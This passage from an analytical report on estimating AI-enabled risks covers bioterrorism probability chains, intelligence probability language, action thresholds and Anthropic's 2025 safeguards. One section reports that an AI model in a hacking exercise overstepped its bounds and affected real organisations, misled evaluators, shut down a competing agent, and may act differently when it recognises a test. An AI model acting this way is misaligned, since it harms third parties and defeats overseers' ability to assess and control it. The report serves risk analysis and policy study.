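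The calculation treats the clues as independent, but they may not be. Military institutes often keep their reports vague whatever they are working on. If vagueness adds no information once the analyst knows that a military institute is involved, the analyst should remove its row, and the results become 10, 38 and 51 per cent. Keeping the row would count the same fact twice and double the estimate for a weapons programme.

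The table also shows what evidence to look for next. Evidence of work on mass production or delivery would distinguish a weapons programme from both alternatives, and so would an inspection of the institute. Even many more examples of covert access would not help distinguish them.

Experiments give limited support to Heuer's method. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami compared analysts who had just trained in the method with colleagues who had not. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Averaging several analysts' answers improved accuracy substantially. The method therefore seems more reliable for choosing what to investigate than for estimating final probabilities.

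### When the suspected actor is an AI system

Sometimes the suspected actor is the AI itself, acting against its operators' wishes. Analysts then face a similar problem, although this does not count as hostile use, which requires a state or group. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked specialists how outsiders might detect an AI system operating beyond human control. All three experts they consulted about behaviour doubted that intent could work as a basis for detection, and one pointed out that nobody has yet established whether current systems have goals as people do. The usual substitute for intent is a *tendency*, meaning how often a system acts in a certain way in a given situation.

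An AI model's tendencies are easier to assess than a state's intentions because testers can run the same situation many times. Analysts could not rerun the summer of 1962 to see how often Khrushchev would send missiles to Cuba. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 11 to 35 per cent.

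The figure applies only to that exercise. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, much as a government behaves well while inspectors are present. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this among its limitations. The company argues, partly from its experience with earlier models, that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden faults of this kind. That reasoning has the same form as the argument from "Soviet practice to date", and the company acknowledges that tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

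ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from February's "very low" to "low" after testing Mythos 5. In the tests, which used deliberately extreme conditions, the model misled evaluators and shut down a competing AI agent.

METR then checked the company's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed in October that the risk as of July was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on how it had trained the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly brief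 and relied on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but made no redactions.

Limited capability is a sound basis for a low estimate when intent or tendency is unknown, because in Singer's formula a small enough capability keeps the product small whatever the other term is. But the estimate holds only while capability stays limited, which may not be long. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic would need much stronger evidence about a more capable model's tendencies to support the same rating.

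## Combining capability and intent into a probability

Singer's product of capability and intent has no unit, so nobody can compare a score of 0.09 with the risk of a flood. An analyst can get round this by multiplying quantities that do have units:

*expected harm per year = able actors × chance that each tries in a year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds*

Suppose 1,000 people could carry out an attack, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying in a given year, a tenth of attempts succeed, and each successful attack kills 5,000 people. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.1 per cent a year, and the expected toll is 5 deaths a year. This is an average over a very long period in which almost every year has no deaths.

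AI can change every link in the chain. It can increase the number of capable actors by substituting for expertise. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes expertise as a natural barrier that a general-purpose model can now remove. An earlier paper, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), points out that knowledge is only one part of the chain. It cites a RAND exercise with 45 participants, in which attack plans by groups with a language model did not score significantly better than plans by groups with only the internet. That exercise used 2023 models, but participants in Anthropic's later trials wrote much better plans with a model's help.

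AI can also make people more willing to attempt an attack. Somebody who would not spend a year on a project with a 1 per cent chance of success might spend three months on one with a 20 per cent chance. AI can improve the chance of success by helping with planning and secrecy, and increase the harm by pointing to a more dangerous weapon. Defenders can use AI too, for instance to develop a vaccine faster, so some links may weaken.

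### GovAI's model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, works through such a chain for GovAI, a research organisation. The scenario involves individuals or groups of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, who cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti chose these attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference.

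The model groups people by education and divides success into two steps: making a known virus in a laboratory, and overcoming real-world obstacles such as the police. The table gives the central estimates for today. A figure after an arrow is the estimate for a hypothetical AI that enables 10 more in every 100 science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them write a satisfactory attack plan. The last row is the product of the others.

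| Link | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could also overcome real-world obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Annual chance of a release | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

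The first three rows imply that about 20,000 biology PhDs have the capability today. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, the annual chance of a release by someone in this group is 0.6 per cent. Including the other two groups raises the chance to 0.8 per cent. Righetti gives a release a 20 per cent chance of becoming an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.16 per cent today. With the hypothetical AI, the annual chance of an epidemic would be 1.1 per cent.

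The published estimates, 0.15 and 1.05 per cent, differ slightly from a direct calculation because Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, each of which drew every input at random from a range. The published tables label the third link as the share of people who would be caught, but the calculation treats it as the share who succeed.

GovAI's web summary gives lower figures, a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. In the full report, 0.1 and 0.6 per cent are the median estimates of 11 outside reviewers, who estimated that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. Righetti's own estimate rises from 2,000 to 14,000.

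### Which inputs drive the result

Biology PhDs make up about a sixth of capable people today but account for three quarters of the risk, because the model assumes they are ten times as likely to try as other science graduates. With the hypothetical AI, the other science graduates account for 60 per cent of the risk.

Nearly half of the increase comes from an assumption about intent, that people without a biology PhD would be twice as likely to try if success became easier. Without that doubling, the same AI would raise the chance of an epidemic to 0.7 per cent instead of 1.1 per cent. Laboratory trials that test whether AI helps people make a virus can't measure how many more people would want to make one.

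The evidence on intent is also the weakest. Righetti estimated a rate of about 0.01 per million people a year from past attempts with chemical, biological and similar weapons, and about 0.1 from a comparison with attempts to kill American presidents. Public records miss plots that police stopped quietly or that the plotters abandoned. Terrorism also comes in waves, so the rate in a quiet decade may be a poor predictor of the rate in the next.

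The chance that a release becomes an epidemic is also uncertain, and the 20 per cent figure draws heavily on private conversations with experts. But both scenarios use the same figure, so if the true chance were 2 per cent, both estimates would fall tenfold and AI would still multiply the risk by seven. An analyst can therefore trust the ratio more than either estimate, as long as the assumptions about skill and intent hold.

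The published figure of 2,000 deaths a year is the median of the simulations, so half of them gave a higher number. Multiplying 0.15 per cent by the model's central toll of 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths a year. The simulations' 90 per cent range runs from 146 to 35,000. If the results follow the skewed curve that usually comes from multiplying uncertain numbers, the mean is about 9,000.

Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that the mean is misleading when the probabilities of the links in a chain are uncertain over several orders of magnitude, because a few extreme combinations dominate it. That is a good reason to show the median as well. But a government comparing expected deaths across threats needs the mean, because most of the deaths would occur in those extreme combinations.

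### How the reviewers differed

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed a draft, spent about five hours on their own estimates and could revise them after seeing each other's answers. The group medians were close to Righetti's, but reading the draft first may have pulled them in that direction.

Individual answers varied much more. For some inputs, one reviewer's 90 per cent range did not overlap with another's. The median specialist thought the hypothetical AI would leave 350,000 people able to make a virus, compared with Righetti's estimate of 981,000, and would raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. The typical range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of people able to make a virus, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths.

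One reviewer doubted that AI would solve the technical problems for a lone attacker, while another expected a stronger effect than most people do. A third objected that the method "seems like it would compound any errors in estimation".

### What multiplication hides

Multiplying average chances is correct only if the steps are independent, and people who succeed at one step are often better at the next. Suppose a tenth of would-be attackers are highly capable, with a 50 per cent chance of making a weapon and an 80 per cent chance of avoiding the police. For the rest, the chances are 1 and 10 per cent. The averages for the whole group are 5.9 and 17 per cent, which multiply to 1 per cent. But 4.1 per cent actually succeed at both, because nearly all the successes come from the capable tenth.

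Righetti warned reviewers about this error, known as the multiple-stage fallacy, and asked them to estimate each link for people who had already passed the earlier ones. One reviewer replied that the laboratory and real-world links were too intertwined to separate. An analyst who can't separate two links should estimate them as one.

In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised the formula that US agencies used for terrorism, threat × vulnerability × consequence, partly because attackers choose their targets after seeing what the defender has done. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an enemy will try to black out a city. An attack would have a 60 per cent chance of success through the grid's control software and a 50 per cent chance through the gas supply. The enemy would choose the software, so the risk of a blackout is 6 per cent. The city then secures the software, cutting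 the chance of success there to 20 per cent. A calculation that assumes the enemy will still attack the software puts the risk at 2 per cent, but an enemy that switches to the gas supply keeps it at 5 per cent.

Intent can also change faster than capability, so an estimate for next year should include the chance of such a change, even if the analyst is sure nobody intends an attack now.

### When the actor is a state

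Righetti leaves states out, and adding them to the table would not work because a rate per million makes sense for 20 million graduates but not for one government. AI also adds less to the basic abilities of a state that already has laboratories and specialists.

The largest change is in intent, because a victim can deter a state by threatening to retaliate. Suppose a government values an act of secret sabotage at 10 units and expects to lose 50 if the victim identifies it. The sabotage is worthwhile only if the government puts the chance of identification below 20 per cent. If AI lowers that chance from 30 to 15 per cent, the sabotage becomes worthwhile, even though the government can do no more damage than before. The same change would hardly affect a lone attacker who does not expect to survive.

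For a state, the analyst should replace the rate of attempts with the chance of an order in different circumstances. Take the question about Taiwan's electricity in 2027, with its threshold of 100,000 customers. The inputs below are illustrative:

- the chance of a severe crisis, such as a blockade, is 5 per cent
- the chance that Beijing orders a cyberattack on the grid is 40 per cent in a crisis and 0.5 per cent otherwise
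- the chance that AI plays a large enough part to count is 70 per cent
- the chance that the attack cuts off enough customers is 50 per cent.

The chance of an order is 5% × 40% + 95% × 0.5%, or about 2.5%. Multiplying by the last two inputs gives 0.9%. An analyst who considered only peacetime intent would get 0.2%.

If relations worsened and the chance of a crisis rose to 30 per cent, the estimate would reach 4.3 per cent, nearly five times as high, without any change in the AI or the grid. Even a perfect hacking agent would only double the original estimate, by raising the chance of success from 50 to 100 per cent. For this question, the analyst should therefore spend more time on the politics than on the latest test scores.

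### The survey of experts and forecasters

Analysts can also ask people to estimate the final probability directly. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the annual risk, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. This question covers states and laboratory accidents as well as lone attackers, but its death threshold is ten times GovAI's.

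The median expert put the probability at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent assuming that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

The experts' estimate is not necessarily 1.5 per cent now. A person's overall forecast has to be the average of their forecasts with and without the capability, weighted by how likely they think the capability is. Someone who gave 0.3 per cent overall and 1.5 per cent with the capability must therefore have seen at most a 20 per cent chance of its arriving by early 2026, the date in the question. When it arrived sooner than expected, that person could either raise the overall forecast or decide that the test was a poorer sign of danger than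 it had seemed. The Active Site trial gives some support to the second response, because o3 was among the models that failed to help beginners complete the core tasks. The institute would have to ask the experts again to find out which they chose.

The medians also hide large disagreements. Righetti shows individual answers to some of the survey's narrower questions. Estimates of how often science graduates would try to cause an epidemic ran from about 0.01 to 100 per million people a year, though some respondents who gave the highest estimates may have misread the question. On whether anyone already knows of a virus design that could start an epidemic, answers fell into two clusters far apart, so a median between them may be a figure that hardly any respondent believes.

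The survey and the GovAI model give similar results, but they are not independent. Righetti used survey answers as evidence for several inputs, and the institute recommended the model's five superforecaster reviewers because they had given good answers in the survey. However, Righetti reports arriving at 0.15 per cent without knowing the survey's figure of 0.3 per cent.

### Whether such probabilities are fit for policy

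The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of number as a basis for government action. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability only from the frequency of similar past events, a reliable theory, or personal judgement. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar past events and no theory like the physics of asteroid impacts. That leaves judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". After AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other in a 2022 tournament, their median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent respectively.

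A forecaster's good track record doesn't show that their estimates of very rare risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 per cent. The second might exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

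Some critics object to forecasts of extinction but accept forecasts of AI milestones. Forecasts of attacks by lone individuals fall somewhere in between. Census data can support an estimate of the number of graduates, and natural pandemics give some idea of the death toll, but nothing comparable supports an estimate of the rate of attempts. Waiting to see whether attacks occur would not help much either, because a century without an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would favour an annual risk of 0.1 per cent over 0.6 per cent by odds of only 1.7 to 1.

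Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus at the time, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much. If the evidence is too poor to support such estimates, neither side can justify its own.

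She also values numbers because they show change. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34 per cent. By late January it was 45 per cent, and on 11 February it rose to 70 per cent, two days after one news outlet published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This is good evidence for numerical forecasts of a state's decision when preparations are visible and the answer comes within months, but much weaker evidence for forecasts of a rare epidemic, where neither condition holds.

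The objection is strong enough to rule out treating 0.6 per cent as a measurement. But the chain still shows how much each assumption matters, and a critic can replace any of them and recalculate. Narayanan and Kapoor advise policymakers to demand a clear explanation of the process and evidence behind a forecast. That advice is easier to follow with a chain than with a single number from a survey.

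### Reporting the probability

Intelligence agencies usually report probabilities in words with fixed meanings. The American scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies. British government analysts use a similar scale called the probability yardstick.

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
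| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

These scales are too coarse for rare disasters. Annual risks of 0.1 and 0.6 per cent are both a "remote chance" in Britain and fall below the lowest American band, so a sixfold increase would leave the wording unchanged. The wording also depends on the period. Over ten years, a risk of 0.6 per cent a year comes to 5.8 per cent, which an American analyst would call "very unlikely" instead of "remote". The analyst should therefore give the number, its range and the period next to the word.

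*Confidence* is a separate judgement about how well founded the estimate is. Under the ODNI directive, it may depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analysts' understanding of the topic. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

The rule exists because readers confused probability with confidence. A study by the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019, reports that senior officials struggled with sentences that contained both. An analyst who writes "We assess with low confidence that the state has hidden a fault in the model" may mean a 60 per cent chance based on one doubtful source, but a minister can easily read it as "probably not" and stop worrying.

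Analysts also have trouble with the distinction between probability and confidence. The National Intelligence University found that agencies disagreed about what determines confidence and that most products seemed to use "moderate" by default. Its example of a combination that makes no sense is a judgment, made with low confidence, that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow. Invasions are rare, so only strong evidence could justify near certainty. A low probability with low confidence can make sense, because an event's rarity may justify a low estimate even when there is little evidence about the particular case. Low confidence then means that new evidence could change the estimate a great deal.

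For the Taiwan question, halving or doubling both the chance of a crisis and the chance of an order during one gives a range of about 0.3 to 3 per cent. An analyst could write:

> There is a remote chance, about 1 per cent, that an organisation directed by the Chinese government will use AI to cut electricity to at least 100,000 customers in Taiwan during 2027. Reasonable changes to our assumptions give a range of 0.3 to 3 per cent. Our confidence in this estimate is low because we have no direct evidence of what the Chinese government would order, and because the figure depends heavily on our assumption that a severe crisis has a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Low confidence means that new evidence could change the estimate substantially, not that the attack is less likely. If a severe crisis began, we would raise the estimate to about 14 per cent.

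The last sentence matters most to a minister, who might otherwise remember "about 1 per cent" on the first day of a blockade.

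## Deciding whether to act before there is proof

A minister who reads that an attack has "a remote chance, about 1 per cent" still has to decide whether to spend money to prevent it. The answer depends on how much harm the attack would do, how much of that harm a measure would prevent, and what the measure costs.

### The action threshold

The *action threshold* is the probability of harm above which a measure is worth its cost. Let *p* be the annual probability of the harm, *H* its size in money, *s* the share of it that the measure would prevent, and *C* the measure's annual cost. On average the measure saves *p* × *s* × *H* a year, so it pays when that amount exceeds *C*. Dividing both sides by *s* × *H* gives the rule:

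*act if p > C / (s × H)*

Suppose an epidemic started with AI's help would do $1 trillion of damage, and a measure would prevent half of it. If the measure costs $2 billion a year, the threshold for acting is a 2/500, or 0.4 per cent, chance of the epidemic each year. If it costs $500 billion a year, the threshold is 100 per cent, so the measure would only break even if the epidemic were certain to come every year.

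| Annual cost | Action threshold | If the annual risk is 0.1 to 0.6 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.02% | Pays throughout the range |
| $2 billion | 0.4% | Undecided |
| $20 billion | 4% | Does not pay anywhere in the range |
| $500 billion | 100% | Never pays |

The range in the last column comes from the outside reviewers of GovAI's model of lone attackers. Their median estimates were 0.1 per cent for today and 0.6 per cent with a hypothetical AI that gives much more help. This sixfold range is narrow enough to settle three of the four rows.

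The cost and the probability must cover the same period, because comparing a yearly cost with a probability per decade makes acting look more worthwhile than it is. The cost should also include what honest users lose, minus any side benefits. If $2 billion a year spent on respirators and disease surveillance also prevents $1.5 billion a year in losses from natural outbreaks, the net cost is $500 million a year and the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent.

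Under the rule, a dollar lost in a catastrophe counts the same as any other dollar. A government that doubts its country could recover from the harm may reasonably act somewhat below the threshold, but it should say how far below.

### What more information is worth

Suppose the analyst thinks that annual risks of 0.1 and 0.6 per cent are equally likely. The average is 0.35 per cent, so the $2 billion measure would save $1.75 billion a year, slightly less than it costs. Without more evidence, the government should turn it down. But if the true risk is 0.6 per cent, the measure would save $3 billion a year, and turning it down would lose $1 billion a year.

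A perfect study would let the government adopt the measure only when the risk is high. This would gain $1 billion half the time, or $500 million on average, which is the most it should pay for any study to guide one year's decision. Real studies are sometimes wrong. One that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth $250 million. One that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because a "high" result would raise the estimate only to the threshold of 0.4 per cent, which would give the government no reason to change its decision.

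Active Site's laboratory trial of AI help for beginners cost $1.9 million. At that price, a trial pays for itself if it has a 1 in 500 chance of getting the government to adopt the measure when the risk is high. But the trial can only measure skill, not how many more people would try.

No study could justify the $500 billion measure, because no result would make it worth the cost. Officials who ask for more research before deciding should therefore be able to name a result that would change their decision, since otherwise the research will only delay it.

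### What waiting costs

Suppose the government can learn the true risk after one year. If it has to commit now to the $2 billion measure for ten years, it should expect to lose $2.5 billion. If it can adopt the measure now and cancel it after a year if the risk proves low, it should expect to gain $4.25 billion. The right to cancel accounts for the whole difference, because the measure and the estimate are the same in both cases.

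Waiting a year before deciding is slightly better still, at $4.5 billion, because the average risk starts below the threshold. That result holds only if the evidence would arrive without the measure. If the government can learn only by running the measure, as with a duty to report incidents, it learns nothing by waiting. If the analyst gave the higher figure more weight, bringing the average to 0.5 per cent, a year's delay would cost $500 million. Any lead time would add to the cost of delay.

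Some choices also can't be reversed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that nobody can recall an *open-weight* model, one whose internal numbers are free to download, once a developer has released it. Delaying a release that might be dangerous is reversible, because the developer can end the delay at any time.

Laws fall between these extremes. A parliament can repeal a rule, but once it is in force, officials have jobs enforcing it and large companies have paid to comply, so both may want to keep it. An expiry date helps, because the rule's supporters then have to argue for it again with whatever evidence has come in.

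### Typical measures compared

The ranking below is a rough judgement, from the cheapest and most reversible measures to the most expensive and lasting.

| Measure | Cost | How far it can be undone | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Low, often a few million dollars a trial | Completely | Information |
| Reporting duties | Low, mostly staff time | Easily, though published facts stay public | Information |
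| Access limits | Moderate, and concentrated on a few professions | Quickly, though users don't get lost work back | Fewer capable attackers |
| Defences useful against many threats | Moderate to high | The money is gone, but the equipment keeps its uses | Less harm from any source |
| Bans | High | Slowly, since suppliers and skills may have gone | Removes one route to harm |

Testing and reporting prevent almost no harm by themselves, so *s* is close to zero and applying the threshold formula would rule them out at any price. That result is misleading, because they are worth having for the better decisions that follow, provided someone reads the reports.

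Anthropic (2026) proposes reporting duties for the largest developers, including a risk report every six months and notice to the government within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes graded access limits, with tools sorted by risk and legitimacy checks for people who want the riskier ones.

Defences such as stockpiles and disease surveillance rank fourth by cost, but work on them may need to start first. Anthropic warns that they take years to build and that nobody can set them up during a crisis. Bans aimed at another country may also provoke it.

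### The evidence dilemma

In a report that over 100 experts helped to write, Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the *evidence dilemma*. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report doesn't recommend a way out, but it does give a reason not to count on waiting. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

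The dilemma is much worse for some measures than for others, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) bases its argument on that difference. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient, while *process* regulation limits how they do it, like a rule requiring nutrition labels. Poor scientific understanding can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to go ahead with process regulation, because governments come to understand the risk through registration, risk assessments and incident reports.

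They also argue that the available evidence is biased towards inaction. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Harms that are easy to measure get more study than diffuse ones, and a good safety record can mislead, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger broke up on its tenth flight. In earlier disputes over tobacco and climate change, industries facing regulation called for more proof to delay it.

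People have sometimes demanded evidence as a tactic, but that history doesn't prove that any particular demand is insincere. The case for process rules is stronger because it holds even if every critic is sincere. Casper and his co-authors list 15 such rules. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United States had fully adopted one each.

Casper and colleagues answer the objection that the rules would burden developers by saying that the leading companies have already promised to do much of what the rules require. In response to the objection that reporting would lead to tougher rules later, they say this would happen only if the information persuaded people. They are too quick, though, to call the cost of registration practically negligible. Filing one form costs little, but complying with 15 duties would be expensive, and the benefit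 depends on the government having enough staff to read what developers submit.

In a 2024 article that Casper and his co-authors criticize, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy." Casper and his co-authors found the article's milestones too vague to act on, and objected that five of its authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Bommasani and a larger group have since made more specific proposals. They want governments to reward testing before release, require companies to publish more about their safety practices, collect reports of harm after release, and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith.

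That leaves little disagreement about measures that impose only a small burden. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also discusses the evidence dilemma, and adds that governments can change companies' incentives without regulating them directly, for instance by encouraging insurance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers because researchers need the evidence. The remaining dispute is about burdensome measures that are hard to reverse. There, Bommasani's demand for strong evidence agrees with the threshold formula, which requires a higher probability as the burden increases.

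### Resilience instead of probabilities

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject both probabilities of AI catastrophe and the wider cost-benefit calculation as a basis for policy. They argue that nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost to a restriction or be sure whether it would help or harm. They also hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to build a model therefore needs a stronger justification than funding a defence, even if the two cost the same.

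They recommend *resilience*, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working, instead of prediction. Much of it consists of "no regret" policies, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for software makers who want to use AI in defence. The side benefits of these policies cover their cost, so the formula's threshold for acting is zero and nobody has to agree on a probability.

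They oppose most attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so people would get around the restrictions. If many products depended on a handful of models, one flaw would expose them all. If they are right that such restrictions make catastrophe more likely, *s* is negative and no probability could justify the restrictions. One of Anthropic's own cases supports the point about getting around restrictions, since an operator whose accounts the company had banned later sent biology questions to more permissive models.

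Their objection to probabilities is weaker when the formula is used to find how high the risk must be to justify a measure. An official who can't say whether the risk is 0.1 or 0.6 per cent can still say that it is above 0.02 per cent, which is enough to justify the $100 million measure. When the plausible range extends both above and below the threshold, as it does for the $2 billion measure, they are right that the calculation can't settle whether to act.

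Resilience also takes time to build. Narayanan and Kapoor note that restricting dangerous materials and equipment works against bioterrorists whether or not they use AI. But if AI enables hundreds of thousands more people to make a virus, existing defences will face many more attempts before new ones are ready. Limiting access to AI, even imperfectly, may still be worthwhile for those few years, provided governments use the time to build the new defences.

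### The one per cent doctrine and the precautionary principle

In November 2001 American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met leaders of al-Qaeda. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice-President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that the scientists were helping to build a bomb, the government had to respond as though it were certain. Suskind named his 2006 book after this *one percent doctrine*.

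If a threat would do $1 trillion of harm and half of that could be prevented, a 1 per cent annual risk justifies spending up to $5 billion a year. Treating the risk as certain would justify up to $500 billion, a hundred times too much. A government that followed the doctrine consistently would have to treat every other 1 per cent threat as certain too, and would soon run out of money and soldiers. Cheney was right that a small chance of a nuclear attack deserves an urgent response. A 1 per cent chance is plainly enough to justify questioning the scientists, but going to war requires a far higher probability.

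The doctrine resembles strong forms of the *precautionary principle* from environmental policy, which forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe. The threshold formula is consistent with the weak form, adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

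The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because precautions carry risks too. A regulator that keeps a new medicine off the market until it is proved safe protects some patients, but others die because they can't get it. Applied to both risks, the principle forbids both approving the medicine and withholding it. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they focus on the more vivid danger.

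The same problem arises with AI and biology. Suppose an access limit costs $2 billion a year directly and also delays treatments worth $1 billion a year. An analyst who counts only the epidemic will miss the cost of the delays and set the threshold at 0.4 per cent. Including it brings the total to $3 billion a year and raises the threshold to 0.6 per cent, the top of the reviewers' range.

Sunstein still accepted a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. It calls for guarding against the worst outcome, as long as the precaution isn't too burdensome and doesn't create comparable dangers of its own. Anthropic tried to do something close to this in May 2025.

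### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

Anthropic grades its protections by AI Safety Level (ASL). It requires the third level, ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the company released Claude Opus 4, it did not know whether the model could give that much help. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. The company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so it applied the ASL-3 protections while it continued testing.

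Anthropic's policy gives a model the higher protections unless testers have shown that it is well short of the dangerous level. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that when there is such doubt, "we want to bias towards caution" (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). The strong precautionary principle would have forbidden the release, but Anthropic released the model and restricted a narrow set of uses. It reserved the right to lift the restrictions if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

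The main safeguard was a set of *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that read each request and answer and block those that would help with a weapon. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop long, detailed assistance and accepted that a user might still extract a single well-known fact. Vetted organisations could apply for exemptions. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems.

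Anthropic said it moved early because it wanted the protections ready before they were needed and because it expected to need practice. Practice matters because a company that waits for proof of danger will be using its first, least refined safeguards on the model that most needs good ones.

The company did not publish the cost in dollars, so any threshold is a guess. If the safeguards cost $100 million a year in computing and lost work, and prevented a tenth of a $1 trillion harm, the threshold would be 0.1 per cent, at the bottom of the reviewers' range. If most attackers could switch to another company's model, so that the safeguards prevented only a hundredth of the harm, the threshold would be 1 per cent, well above the range. The case for one company's safeguards therefore depends heavily on what its rivals do. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards in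 2025 for the same reason as Anthropic, which made each company's safeguards more useful.

Flexibility also lets a company relax precautions when the evidence doesn't justify it, so outsiders need enough information to tell whether a change is justified. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that in 2023 the company promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. It released Opus 4 without a public definition, and a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated.

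### What the safeguards cost users

The early figures looked very good. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), published four months before the decision, tested a version of the system on 5,000 ordinary conversations. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and running the model took 23.7 per cent more computing. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), later versions needed less computing and were harder to defeat.

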